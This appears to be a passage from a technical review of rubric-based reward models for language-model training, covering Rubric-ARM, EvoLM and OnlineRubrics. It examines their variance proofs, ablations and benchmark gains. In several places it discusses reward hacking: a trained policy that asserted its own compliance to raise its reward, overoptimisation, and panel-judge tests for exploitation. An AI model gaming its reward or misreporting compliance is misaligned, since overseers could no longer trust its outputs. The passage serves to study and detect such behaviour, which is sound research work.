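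For the judge, Xu and colleagues hold the rubric fixed. Writing $v(z)$ for the gradient of the log-probability of the correct verdict, they get

$$\mathrm{Var}(g_{\text{judge}} \mid z) = p(z)(1-p(z))\,\|v(z)\|^2.$$

They prove that, under one assumption, the generator's variance is greater than the average of this quantity over rubrics. They conclude that the judge should be trained first because its updates are more stable.

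The comparison is uneven because it counts differences between rubrics in the generator's variance but not in the judge's, which is conditioned on a single rubric. The judge's total variance also has a second term, $\mathrm{Var}_z(p(z)\,v(z))$. Storing the rubric does not remove this term, because the stored rubric is still one random draw. Averaging seven judgements that share a rubric divides the judge noise by seven but leaves the second term unchanged, whereas averaging seven judgements, each under a fresh rubric, divides both by seven. Reusing a rubric saves computation and makes successive updates more consistent with each other, but it gives a less accurate estimate of the gradient of the judge's objective.

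The assumption also does most of the work. It requires

$$\frac{\|u(z)\|}{\|v(z)\|} > \sqrt{\frac{1-p(z)}{1-p(z)+C\,p(z)}},$$

where $C$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the generator's gradient varies across rubrics. If the judge is right 70% of the time and $C$ is 0.5, the generator's gradient must be at least 68% as large as the judge's. The proof is little more than a rearrangement of this inequality. Xu and colleagues call the condition mild because the generator and the judge write texts of similar length, but they report no measurements of the gradients or of $C$. The argument from length also conflicts with their definitions, in which $v$ covers only the verdict and treats the judge's written reasoning as given. If $v$ included the reasoning, the judge's formula would be missing the variance that comes from sampling different explanations.

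The analysis also does not describe the estimator used in training. Under its formula for the generator, a perfect judge would raise total variance in the sky example from 0.30 to 0.62, because every rubric would earn a reward of 1 and the formula subtracts nothing from it. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so with every reward equal to 1 the gradient would be zero. The generator's rewards also come from the judge's single most probable verdict, so each rubric's verdict is fixed and the judge-noise term is zero.

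Whether to train the judge or the generator first depends on how much an improved judge helps the generator afterwards. Experiments would be needed to measure this even if there were a sound proof that generator updates are noisier.

### Where the 4.7 points come from

| System | Average accuracy on ten sets of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, writing and applying rubrics | 58.9 |
| Best 7B reasoning judge (RM-R1) | 61.7 |
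| Rubric-RM | 70.1 |
| Best 32B reasoning judge (RM-R1) | 74.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8 |
| Rubric-ARM, majority of five verdicts | 76.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5 |

Xu and colleagues report an average gain of 4.7%. The gain is in percentage points, from 70.1 to 74.8, and is measured against Rubric-RM, the system from *OpenRubrics* that used only supervised training. The same sentence of the paper also mentions reasoning judges, but the lead is 13.1 points over those of similar size and 0.8 points over the best 32B model. When both rubric systems take a majority of five verdicts, the lead over Rubric-RM is 3.2 points.

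Rubric-RM has the same base model as Rubric-ARM and similar training data, so its score roughly indicates how Rubric-ARM would perform after the warm-up alone. If so, the 4.7-point gain is the joint effect of training the generator and the judge by reinforcement learning. No experiment removes the warm-up or trains the generator against a judge frozen once the warm-up ends, so the results don't separate the effect of better rubrics from that of a better judge.

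In one published example, the error seems to come from the judge. The prompt asks for exactly two paragraphs about Nextcloud, a file-storage system, with the keywords "cloud storage" and "open-source". Both systems' rubrics include the paragraph limit and the keywords, but only Rubric-RM's judge miscounted the paragraphs in the correct response. Xu and colleagues suggest that Rubric-RM's longer rubric, with 12 criteria against Rubric-ARM's 8, confused its judge. Giving that judge the shorter rubric would have tested this.

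Rubric-ARM also did better on WritingPreferenceBench, a set of creative-writing comparisons that neither system trained on. Its reported average was 63.2%, against 60.3% for the other system. The unweighted means of the eight published genre scores are 62.7% and 58.8%, so the lead may be slightly larger than reported. The two systems tied on scripts and role-play.

### Does it matter which part goes first?

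Two ablations changed the training procedure. One updated the generator before the judge in each round, and the other removed the judge's format reward.

| Version | Average of ten | Precise IF | Average of the other nine | Average of ten, five verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8 | 41.9 | 78.4 | 76.2 |
| Generator first | 72.4 | 24.4 | 77.6 | 74.9 |
| No format reward | 72.6 | 25.6 | 77.8 | 75.5 |

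Most of the loss in both cases comes from Precise IF, the RewardBench 2 subset on following exact instructions. On the other nine sets, training the generator first lowered scores by 0.8 points on average, though it raised them on four. Voting also recovered much of the loss on Precise IF, raising the generator-first version from 24.4% to 39.4%. This suggests that the ablation made the judge's verdicts on exact instructions more erratic. It is weaker evidence that the ablated model learned worse criteria.

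Swapping the order also changes which update comes last. The standard version ends by fitting the generator to the final judge, while the swapped version updates the judge once more after the generator has finished training. The standard order may therefore help because of how training ends, whereas the variance argument concerns how it begins. Adding a final generator update to the swapped version would distinguish the two explanations.

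### Stability when the responses change places

Many judges favour a response because it comes first, or because it comes second. Xu and colleagues measured judges' accuracy on six sets of comparisons with the responses in their original order, with every pair reversed, and with a random mix of the two orders. For each judge they averaged the gap between its best and worst results.

| Judge | Average gap in accuracy, in points |
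|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 22.1 |
| RM-R1-7B, from DeepSeek | 6.2 |
| RM-R1-7B, from Qwen2.5 | 4.6 |
| Rubric-RM | 2.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 1.3 |

Reversing the order of the responses moved RRM-7B's accuracy on one set from 29.6% to 75.8%. Rubric-ARM's largest gap on any set was 1.8 points. Random ordering during training is a likely cause of this stability, though Rubric-RM was already fairly stable. If the preferred response came first in half the pairs, a judge that always favoured the first response would have the same accuracy in both orders, so this measure can miss some bias. Stability also doesn't show that the judge uses the rubric, since a judge that ignored it could be just as consistent.

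### Policies trained with Rubric-ARM

To train a policy, the generator writes a rubric for the prompt and the judge compares two sampled responses in both orders. Pairs with consistent verdicts become training data for DPO. The iterative version samples new responses from the updated policy and repeats the process. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in every case.

| Benchmark | Before training | DPO, Rubric-RM | DPO, Rubric-ARM | Iterative DPO, Rubric-RM | Iterative DPO, Rubric-ARM |
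|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 77.3 | 79.5 | 80.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| InfoBench (detailed instructions) | 78.1 | 83.0 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 85.0 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 28.2 | 33.7 | 35.0 | 33.7 | 35.4 |
| Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval | 41.0 | 48.6 | 51.7 | 51.3 | 53.4 |
| WildBench (real user requests) | 48.7 | 53.6 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.7 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 37.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 39.3 |

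Rubric-ARM came out ahead in every comparison, by 0.1 to 3.1 points with ordinary DPO and 0.5 to 2.1 points with iterative DPO. These margins are smaller than its lead as a reward model. The tables don't report the spread across repeated runs, so the consistency of the results is more convincing than any single difference.

Xu and colleagues also trained the policy with GRPO. The judge compared each sampled response with the policy's most probable response, in both orders, and the reward was the fraction of the two comparisons that the sample won. The average score over IFEval, IFBench and AlpacaEval rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when RM-R1 was the judge. The IFEval score alone rose from 77.3 to about 81.

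Two of the same researchers, Liu and Wang (2026), later reported a less favourable result in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*. They used GRPO to train a policy with the most accurate pairwise rubric reward model in their comparison, probably Rubric-ARM. The policy asserted its own compliance and scored below its starting point on IFEval. If a policy can raise its reward by claiming to have followed the instructions, the judge has a weakness that accuracy on fixed preference pairs may not reveal.

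### Would a different rubric change the verdict?

Xu and colleagues report no test of whether their trained judge uses the rubric. In the nearest comparison, which involves other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% as a direct judge and 71.3% with rubrics from GPT-4.1 Mini. Nearly half of that gain came from Precise IF, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. This shows that rubrics can affect an untrained judge, but not what a judge does after several rounds of reward for matching labels.

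Swapping the rubric in Rubric-ARM's input for one of the same form that reverses the deciding criterion would be a better test than deletion alone. The judge has always had a rubric in training, so without one it might do worse simply because the input looked unfamiliar.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a reversal test on an untrained judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The judge decided whether answers to medical questions met a criterion, then decided again after another model had rewritten the criterion to mean the opposite. The verdict should always have changed, but it did so for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. A second test kept the criterion the same and replaced an answer meant to satisfy it with one meant to violate it. The verdict changed as expected in 37.7% of 493 cases. Some of the rewritten criteria and answers may have been faulty, since a 7B model produced them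 and the researchers checked them only qualitatively. Still, the results suggest that a judge of this size can largely disregard a criterion before any training on preference labels.

The most informative experiment for Rubric-ARM would pair each generator, its own and Rubric-RM's, with each system's judge. Xu and colleagues report only the matched pairs, 70.1% for Rubric-RM and 74.8% for Rubric-ARM. If Rubric-ARM's judge also reached about 74% with Rubric-RM's rubrics, nearly all of the gain would come from the judge. If its accuracy fell to 71%, the new rubrics would matter, though perhaps only to the judge trained with them. *RubricBench* (2026) uses part of this design by replacing a system's own rubrics with human-written ones, and OpenRubrics is among the systems it tests.

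A further control would be to train a judge on the same labels without rubrics. Kawabata and Sugawara did this when testing C2, whose judge can reject a misleading rubric. With Qwen3-8B, giving the judge trained without rubrics a set from the untrained base model raised its accuracy by less than a point.

Checking a judge's assessment of each criterion would show more than checking only its final verdict. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes RubricEval, a benchmark that tests whether a judge is right about each item in a rubric. Rubric-ARM's judge already writes an assessment of every criterion, so researchers could compare those assessments with human ones and check whether the final choice follows from them.

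### Alternatives to one frozen judge or one trained judge

A generator trained with a single judge may learn wording that works only for that judge. Li and colleagues also trained generators with several judges and tested the rubrics with judges not used in training. With Qwen3-8B as the new judge, the best of these generators scored 66.1% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, against 63.4% for the generator trained with one judge. On RewardBench 2 it scored slightly lower, 61.9% against 62.4%, which does not fit the paper's statement that training with several judges was consistently better.

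Other evidence on transfer is mixed. *GenRubric* (2026) switched to a different judge model for evaluation, and its trained generators still beat their untrained versions at all three sizes and on all four measures. *RubricArmor* (2026) found that trained generators did well on difficult chat comparisons but had lower average accuracy than a model that was only prompted to write a rubric, with the largest problems in mathematics and safety. Trained generators may therefore be more sensitive to a change of subject than to a change of judge.

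Designers can also structure the judge's output so that the rubric is harder to ignore. In Liu and Wang's system, ReVeR, the judge scores one response at a time and never names a winner. It marks each mandatory rule as met or not and gives each quality criterion a score from 0 to 100. A fixed formula adds these up so that a response that meets more mandatory rules always ranks higher, and the quality scores only break ties. The judge learns by imitating a larger model that saw neither the competing response nor the preference label. The labels are used only to filter the examples, and 30,310 of 41,388 preference pairs passed. A judge could still give generous marks to a response it favours, but a reader could see those marks under each criterion.

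Liu and Wang then froze this judge and trained the generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the preferred response scored higher. Preference accuracy rose, but the rubrics matched expert-written ones less closely. Freezing the judge prevents it from learning to bypass the rubric, but the generator can still move towards criteria that predict which response is preferred without capturing why it is better.

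## Do learned rubrics train better policies?

A reward can rank fixed preference pairs well and still train a poor policy, because the policy soon writes responses unlike any in those pairs. The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who measured both how accurately EvoLM's rubrics rank responses and how well its policy performs.

### One model in two roles

A single copy of Qwen3-8B acts as both policy and rubric generator, with a different prompt for each role. Training switches roles every 50 updates. In a policy phase, each update uses 64 prompts. The model writes one rubric and samples eight responses for each prompt, and the frozen Qwen3-1.7B judge scores each response under that rubric. GRPO then updates the policy on those scores. In a rubric phase, GRPO trains the generator on the judge's margins for pairs of responses. The full run has 500 policy updates, or ten cycles.

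Because the roles share weights, an update for one also changes the network that performs the other. Li and colleagues tested the effect of sharing by using two separate copies of Qwen3-8B instead. With separate copies, the rubrics became slightly more accurate, but the policy's average score stayed at 69.3%. The main benefit of sharing weights is therefore lower memory use.

The pairs come from the policy's own outputs, without annotator labels, and are built in three ways. *Temporal contrast* pairs a current response with one the policy wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier and labels the current one as preferred. The *inferred-question* method gives the policy an existing response and asks it to guess the question. The policy then answers the guessed question, and that answer becomes the rejected response. In the *rubric-conditioned* method, the policy answers once with a rubric in its prompt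 and once without, and the answer written with the rubric is labelled as preferred.

The paper contradicts itself about which of these it used. The method description gives the default configuration as a random mixture of all three, but the ablation table marks temporal contrast alone as the main configuration, with the headline score of 69.3%. The mixture scored 67.8%. Rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 67.5%, so the lead over them is 1.8 points with temporal contrast alone and 0.3 points with the mixture.

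### When later counts as better

Temporal contrast relies on the policy improving steadily, but the improvement over a few dozen updates may be slight. Suppose the policy solves a maths problem 80% of the time at one step and 82% of the time 60 steps later. If we draw one response from each step, both are right or both are wrong in 69% of pairs. In the other 31%, the later response is correct only 53% of the time, so labelling it as the better one is barely more accurate than chance.

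Random errors of this kind slow training but tend to cancel out. Features that change consistently during training are a bigger concern. If early rubrics rewarded bulleted lists, the policy's later responses would contain more lists than its earlier ones, and the next rubric phase would reinforce criteria that favour lists. Shan and Shao name feedback loops and criterion drift among the risks of training rubrics and policies together.

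In EvoLM's version of the ELBO, the observed "preference" records which response came later. The latent criteria that best explain it are therefore the ones that separate the model's newer outputs from its older ones, whether or not the newer ones are better. These criteria may match what people value, but the objective contains no human preferences to ensure this.

The other two methods also have weaknesses. The inferred-question label is arbitrary if the policy guesses the question perfectly, because both responses then answer the same question. Rubric conditioning is partly circular, because the preferred response was an attempt to satisfy one of the generator's rubrics. A similar rubric would favour that response whether or not the rubric's criteria were good.

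### The main comparison

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B policies with several rewards and averaged each policy's scores on twelve benchmarks covering maths, code, reasoning, knowledge, instruction following and chat. They also measured how well most of the rewards identified good responses on RewardBench 2. RaR, one of the rubric methods they compared, takes its rubrics from GPT-4.1 but has the judge give one overall rating.

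| Source of the reward | RewardBench 2 | Policy average |
|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | 46.0 | 69.3 |
| Generator trained first, then frozen (rubric-conditioned pairs) | 46.0 | 68.3 |
| Generator trained first, then frozen (inferred-question pairs) | 47.2 | 68.0 |
| Rubric-ARM, frozen | 56.1 | 67.5 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B rubrics | 26.2 | 67.5 |
| RaR | not measured | 67.5 |
| GPT-4.1 rubrics | 36.6 | 66.7 |
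| Skywork-RM-V2, a scalar reward model | 86.4 | 59.7 |

The improvements in the paper's abstract are all relative percentages. EvoLM's rubrics "outperform GPT-4.1 on RewardBench-2 by 25.7%", which is a difference of 9.4 points (46.0 versus 36.6). The policy's lead is 3.9% (2.6 points) over GPT-4.1 rubrics and 16% (9.6 points) over the scalar reward model.

In five of its six domains, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can find the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, contains questions with several right answers and uses a different formula. On the other five, the small judge averaged 29.5% with untrained Qwen3-8B rubrics, 34.6% with GPT-4.1 rubrics and 43.9% with EvoLM's. Training made the rubrics much more useful to the judge, but its accuracy started close to chance.

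EvoLM's rubrics reached only 43.4% accuracy on JudgeBench, below the 50% expected from guessing between two responses. This is probably because the 1.7B judge often gives both responses the same score, and ties count as errors.

The most surprising result is in the fifth row of the table. With rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B, the judge ranked responses hardly better than chance on RewardBench 2, yet the policy trained with those rubrics came within 1.8 points of the best policy.

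### Most of the lead comes from code

EvoLM's lead over untrained Qwen3-8B rubrics comes entirely from two code benchmarks. It scored 12.5 points higher on HumanEval+ and 10.1 points higher on MBPP+. On the other ten benchmarks, the policy trained with untrained rubrics was slightly ahead, at 67.8% to EvoLM's 67.7%. HumanEval+ alone accounts for about 90% of EvoLM's lead over GPT-4.1 rubrics.

HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, and its scores varied widely between runs. RaR and the plain GPT-4.1 baseline used the same rubric writer and judge, yet their policies scored 77.4% and 58.7% respectively. By contrast, every Qwen3-8B policy in the main comparison scored between 94% and 96% on grade-school arithmetic. Changes in how the policies format or finish their code could explain the HumanEval+ variation better than changes in programming ability, but confirming this would require inspecting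 the outputs.

The instruction-following scores also suggest a formatting problem. Every Qwen3-8B policy scored between 34% and 40% on IFEval, while Llama-3.1-8B reached 68% when trained with the same rubrics. In the Rubric-ARM experiments, Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, scored 77% on IFEval before any training.

The results tables do not include a score for the untrained Qwen3-8B, which is needed to tell whether each method improved the model. If the untrained model scored 67%, the rubric methods all made small gains or none, and the scalar reward model made the model much worse. If it scored 58%, every method helped, including the scalar reward model. The methods would rank the same in both cases, but the conclusion about learned rubrics would be very different. The tables also report no repeated runs or error estimates.

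### What the ablations say about noise

With a judge of only 0.6 billion parameters, average accuracy on the five RewardBench 2 domains other than Ties fell to 26.3%, barely above chance. The policy trained with that judge still averaged 67.9%, higher than any of the methods Li and colleagues took from other work. They interpret this as robustness, but it could equally mean that the policy's benchmark scores depend very little on the reward.

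Larger judges did not consistently produce better policies. Policies averaged 66.5% with a 4B judge, 67.1% with 8B, 69.0% with 14B and 67.7% with 32B. Li and colleagues suggest that larger judges tolerate vague criteria, which would give the generator less pressure to write precise ones. If so, scores would be expected to decline more steadily as judges get larger, but they rose up to 14B. Switching roles every 2 updates gave 67.9%, every 20 gave 68.6%, every 50 gave 69.3% and every 100 gave 68.7%. The version in which only 23% of rubrics were valid reached 69.5%, the highest score of all.

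Li and colleagues report 24 other versions of EvoLM with a Qwen3-8B policy, which average 67.9% with a standard deviation of about 1 point. Some of these versions may really be worse than the main one, so the spread may not all be noise. But if every version had a true score of 67.9% and results varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 25 would typically reach about 69.9%. The main version's 69.3% could therefore be due to chance. The typical version beat untrained Qwen3-8B rubrics by 0.4 points.

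The case for training the generator and the policy together has a similar problem. Joint training's one-point lead over the best frozen generator also reflects a change in the training pairs, since temporal contrast needs a changing policy. When both procedures used inferred-question pairs, joint training scored 68.6% and the frozen generator 68.0%. With rubric-conditioning pairs, the scores were 68.6% and 68.3%.

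The comparison also gives EvoLM more computation. Every method gets 500 policy updates, but EvoLM needs roughly 500 more to train its generator. Li and colleagues used Rubric-ARM's released generator and judge without further training, so the comparison also leaves out the computation originally used to train them.

### Training other policies with the same rubrics

Li and colleagues froze the trained generator and used it to train two models it had not been used with before. Qwen3-4B averaged 65.2% with its rubrics and 64.4% with GPT-4.1's, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.9% and 45.7%. The rubrics therefore remain usable with another policy, but whether they are better than GPT-4.1's is less certain. Qwen3-4B did better on six benchmarks and worse on six, and most of its lead again came from HumanEval+. Llama scored 8.6 points lower on HumanEval+ with EvoLM's rubrics. Most of its lead came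 from MMLU, a knowledge test on which it scored 71.4% instead of 58.8%, and a rubric is unlikely to add that much knowledge.

The untrained Qwen3-8B would have been a better comparison than GPT-4.1, because its rubrics trained the better policy in the main experiment. Li and colleagues did compare against the untrained base model when they repeated the procedure on other models. For OLMo-3-7B, joint training gave 64.0% and frozen rubrics from the base model gave 63.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B, joint training gave 43.8% and frozen rubrics gave 42.2%, but the policy trained with frozen rubrics had collapsed on AlpacaEval, winning 0.2% of comparisons. Llama also did better with fixed GPT-4.1 rubrics (45.7%) than with joint training.

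These tests evaluate the policies. Two other EvoLM results help assess the criteria themselves. Its rubrics transferred to some other judges, and they agreed with experts more often than the untrained model's rubrics did.

### Finding new criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) also adapts the rubric to a changing policy, but it does not train a rubric generator. Its method, OnlineRubrics, starts with a human-written rubric for each prompt. At each step, it pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the initial model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini lists the differences within each pair that the rubric does not cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After the method removes duplicates, about eight new criteria remain. GPT-4.1-mini then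 judges whether each response meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward for GRPO.

Unlike temporal contrast, this procedure doesn't assume that the newer response is better. The extracting model judges which differences deserve credit, and it is instructed to produce criteria that separate helpful responses from ones that game the system. This avoids EvoLM's dubious labels, but it requires a stronger outside model.

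Rezaei and colleagues treat the true reward as a weighted sum of criteria, some of them missing from the rubric. Let $g_U$ be the policy gradient under the true reward, $g_R$ the gradient under the rubric, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. They prove that

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\,\|w_I\|_1,$$

where the last factor is the total size of the missing weights. For the blue sky question, suppose the true weights are 5 for accuracy, 3 for clarity and 2 for brevity, and the rubric covers only accuracy. The missing weight is 5, and adding clarity reduces it to 2. The theorem does not cover criteria that should not be there. By the same argument, though, adding "mentions violet light" with a weight of 4 would raise the total error in the weights from 2 to 6. More criteria bring the gradient closer to the true one only if most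 of them are right.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and, helpfully, include its scores before training.

| Reward | Held-out rubric score | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Overall rating, no rubric | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 34.5 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
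| With criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| With criteria from pairs (previous policy) | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, come from separate runs trained on expert rubrics. Criteria from pairs of responses gave the best result in every column except the length-controlled one, where using the initial model as the control scored highest, at 31.5%. But on held-out human rubrics, criteria from pairs barely beat criteria from single responses.

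Many of the wins that rubric training adds on AlpacaEval seem to come from longer answers. OnlineRubrics raised the win rate by 25 points over the untrained model, but by only 2.2 points once the benchmark corrected for length. The human-written rubrics raised it by 16.4 points, but the correction erased the whole gain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) discourages long answers during rubric training by deducting up to 0.5 from the reward as a response grows from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens.

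### Rubrics and single scores on equal terms

In the OnlineRubrics experiment, o3-mini gave the overall ratings and GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics, so the advantage of rubrics over ratings can't be separated from the change of judge. *AMARIS* (2026), which improves its rubrics during training, makes a cleaner comparison by using the same scoring model with and without criteria. Policies trained on single scores without criteria did worse than those trained with rubrics on all seven benchmarks, even when the scoring model also received a reference answer where one existed. The gaps ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 points and were largest on open-ended writing.

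The AMARIS comparison is better evidence for rubrics than EvoLM's comparison with Skywork, because both rewards use the same judge model. However, it doesn't control for computation, and AMARIS uses extra computation to revise its rubrics. The single score also came from a prompted judge, which may be weaker than a reward model trained on millions of preferences.

Rubric rewards can take a lot of compute. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on science questions with two rubric judges. Training with an 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.594. Training with a small classifier that read the internal state of Qwen3-1.7B raised it to 0.643, and the 8B judge needed 10.7 times as much judging time. EvoLM also uses Qwen3-1.7B as its judge, but has it write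 out its scores. In Xie, Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-1.7B agreed with GPT-4o on 52% of criteria, weighted by importance, when it wrote out its verdicts, compared with 88% for the classifier. EvoLM might therefore get a much better signal from the same model by using a classifier to read its internal state.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) is an example of a proper equal-compute test. It preregisters its comparisons, runs most of them with 3 to 24 random seeds, and gives both sides the same budget. One reward it tests estimates the value of partial solutions by generating continuations from them, which uses 70% to 91% of that method's tokens. With four continuations, the result was 0.149 below plain GRPO (interval 0.140 to 0.158). A similar test of rubrics would count the tokens used to write rubrics, judge responses and train the generator, and would let the scalar-reward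 policy train longer, until it had used the same total.

### Why would an accurate reward train a poor policy?

The one large effect in EvoLM's main comparison is the low score of the policy trained with the scalar reward model. That policy trails by 7 points even without HumanEval+, with heavy losses on logic puzzles, general reasoning and chat. Li and colleagues say this is consistent with reward overoptimisation, in which a policy raises its reward without improving its responses. Typically the reward keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls.

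They add that co-evolving rubrics can adapt to a policy as it learns, unlike static criteria. Their own baseline results seem to conflict with this. A frozen GPT-4.1 and an untrained Qwen3-8B never adapt either, yet policies trained with their rubrics scored 7 to 8 points higher than the policy trained with the scalar model.

Rubrics do not prevent overoptimisation either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) followed a policy trained with rubric rewards on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench-Hard. The more trustworthy "gold" score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the score the policy was learning to maximise rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

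EvoLM's final scores cannot show whether its scalar run followed this pattern, but the checkpoints that Li and colleagues saved every 25 steps could. If overoptimisation is the explanation, the scalar-reward policy's benchmark scores should rise and then fall while its reward keeps climbing. If the scores fall from the start, the reward was always a bad match for this policy.

A mismatch between the policy and the reward model is quite possible. Malik and colleagues found that a policy can do much worse when its reward model comes from a different model family, even if that reward model scores highly on their benchmark. On their leaderboard, the Llama-based 8B version of Skywork's reward model scored 84.1% and the Qwen-based one 78.4%. Li and colleagues report 86.4% for the version they used, which suggests that they trained a Qwen policy with a Llama-based reward model. Repeating the run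 with the Qwen-based version would be a simple check.

The strength of the reward signal could also matter. A scalar model rarely gives two responses the same score, while a small judge may give many ties and noisy scores, so the scalar run may have moved the policy much further from the original Qwen3-8B. Comparing the policies at the same KL divergence from that model would show whether rubrics produced better changes or just smaller ones.

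Researchers could test whether a rubric-trained policy is exploiting its judge by using the design in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper scores the same responses under the same rubrics with both the training judge and a panel of three frontier models, and the panel counts a criterion as met only if all three models agree. If the training judge's scores rise and the panel's do not, the policy has learned to exploit the judge. This test would not reveal a bad rubric, because the judge and the panel use the same rubrics.

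Benchmark accuracy is a weak guide to policy quality in other settings as well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the policies trained on them with PPO. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.03 and 0.14 for two older personalised benchmarks, and 0.37 for the paper's own benchmark. In EvoLM's comparison, accuracy and policy quality appear to conflict only when the scalar model is included. Among the seven rubric-based methods with both scores, the correlation is weakly positive, at about 0.25.

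*Chasing the Tail* (2025) offers a reason for the weak link. It argues that a reward's accuracy among the best responses is what matters, because training moves the policy towards them. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model can tell a good response from clearly flawed ones, and a reward could do that 86% of the time but still rank excellent responses in the wrong order. One could test this explanation for EvoLM's results by sampling pairs of responses from the late checkpoints of each policy, having people or reliable checks label them, and measuring every reward's accuracy on those pairs.

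## Are the recovered criteria the ones people used?

A rubric can predict which response people prefer, and help train a policy, even if nobody used its criteria to judge the responses. Its criteria only need to favor the same responses as the criteria people did use. Preference labels alone are often not enough to tell which criteria people used, and for some pairs of criteria, no number of labels would be enough.

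### Longer or more complete?

Suppose an annotator labels 20 preference pairs, and in every pair the longer response is also the more complete one. The annotator chooses that response 18 times. They may value completeness or just like long answers. If people follow their criterion 90% of the time, the labels have the same probability under either explanation, $0.9^{18} \times 0.1^2$, or about 0.0015.

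Bayes' rule compares two candidate criteria, $z_1$ and $z_2$, by multiplying their prior odds by a likelihood ratio for each label:

$$\frac{p(z_1 \mid o_1, \dots, o_n)}{p(z_2 \mid o_1, \dots, o_n)} = \frac{p(z_1)}{p(z_2)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(o_i \mid z_1)}{p(o_i \mid z_2)}.$$

Here every ratio in the product is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. A researcher who began 80% confident in completeness ends 80% confident, and one who began at 20% ends at 20%. Another 10,000 pairs of the same kind would not bring them closer to agreement. The labels do favour the first two criteria over a third, "shorter", by a factor of more than 10¹⁵.

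A pair in which the more complete response is also the shorter one would help distinguish a preference for completeness from a preference for length. For the sky question, response C might explain in two sentences why the sky looks blue rather than violet, while response D fills three paragraphs with the history of optics and never mentions violet. Suppose an annotator who wants completeness picks C with probability 0.9, and one who wants length picks it with probability 0.1. A single choice of C then multiplies the odds in favour of completeness by nine, which raises the first researcher's confidence in completeness from 80% to 97% and the second's from 20% to 69%. Pairs of equal length help less. If an annotator who wants length picks at random between them, a choice of the more complete response multiplies the odds by only 1.8, so it takes about four such choices to match one choice of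 C.

The distinction matters once a policy trains on the recovered criterion, because a policy rewarded for length can increase its reward by padding an answer without making it more complete.

### What a single label leaves out

A label also doesn't show which criteria each response met. Xie and colleagues note in their study of small rubric judges that a pairwise comparison collapses all the criteria into one verdict. If a rubric has six equally weighted pass-or-fail criteria, there are 4,096 possible combinations of results for responses A and B, and A scores higher in 1,586 of them. If all the combinations were equally likely beforehand, learning that A won would raise the chance that A met any particular criterion only from 50% to 65%.

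To obtain the missing information, Xie and colleagues built a dataset called PointRubric, in which GPT-4o labelled 4,168 responses on six criteria each, giving 25,008 labels. Human auditors checked 100 of the responses and agreed with 90.9% of GPT-4o's decisions, weighted by importance. Most of the disagreements concerned softer criteria such as completeness, specificity and clarity. When the decisions were added up to choose between two responses, the auditors and GPT-4o picked the same winner in 48 of 50 pairs, so two graders can agree on the winner more often than they agree on individual criteria.

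Per-criterion labels don't show which criteria decided a choice. If someone prefers response A and the labels show that it is both longer and more complete, we still can't tell whether they chose it for its length, its completeness or both.

### Treating responses as treatments

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use hospital records to study a drug. Patients who took the drug may have recovered more often, but researchers can estimate its effect only if some comparable patients went without it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) apply this reasoning to preference data in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They treat the prompt and the two responses as the treatment and the label as the outcome, and aim to predict the label a person would give to a pair that person has not seen.

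Any dataset covers only a small fraction of the texts a model could write, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe texts by latent features, such as topic, correctness and length. They assume *latent sufficiency*, which means that the features determine the reward, so two responses with the same features get the same reward whatever their wording. They also assume *latent positivity*, which means that every combination of the prompt's features and the two responses' features has some chance of appearing in the data. Finally, they assume that each recorded label is the one the person would give to that pair, and that which pair a person sees is unrelated to what they would prefer.

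Let $L(x;y,y')$ be 1 if a person would prefer $y$ to $y'$ for prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise. Under these assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x;y,y')\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[L \mid z_x, z_y, z_{y'}\big],$$

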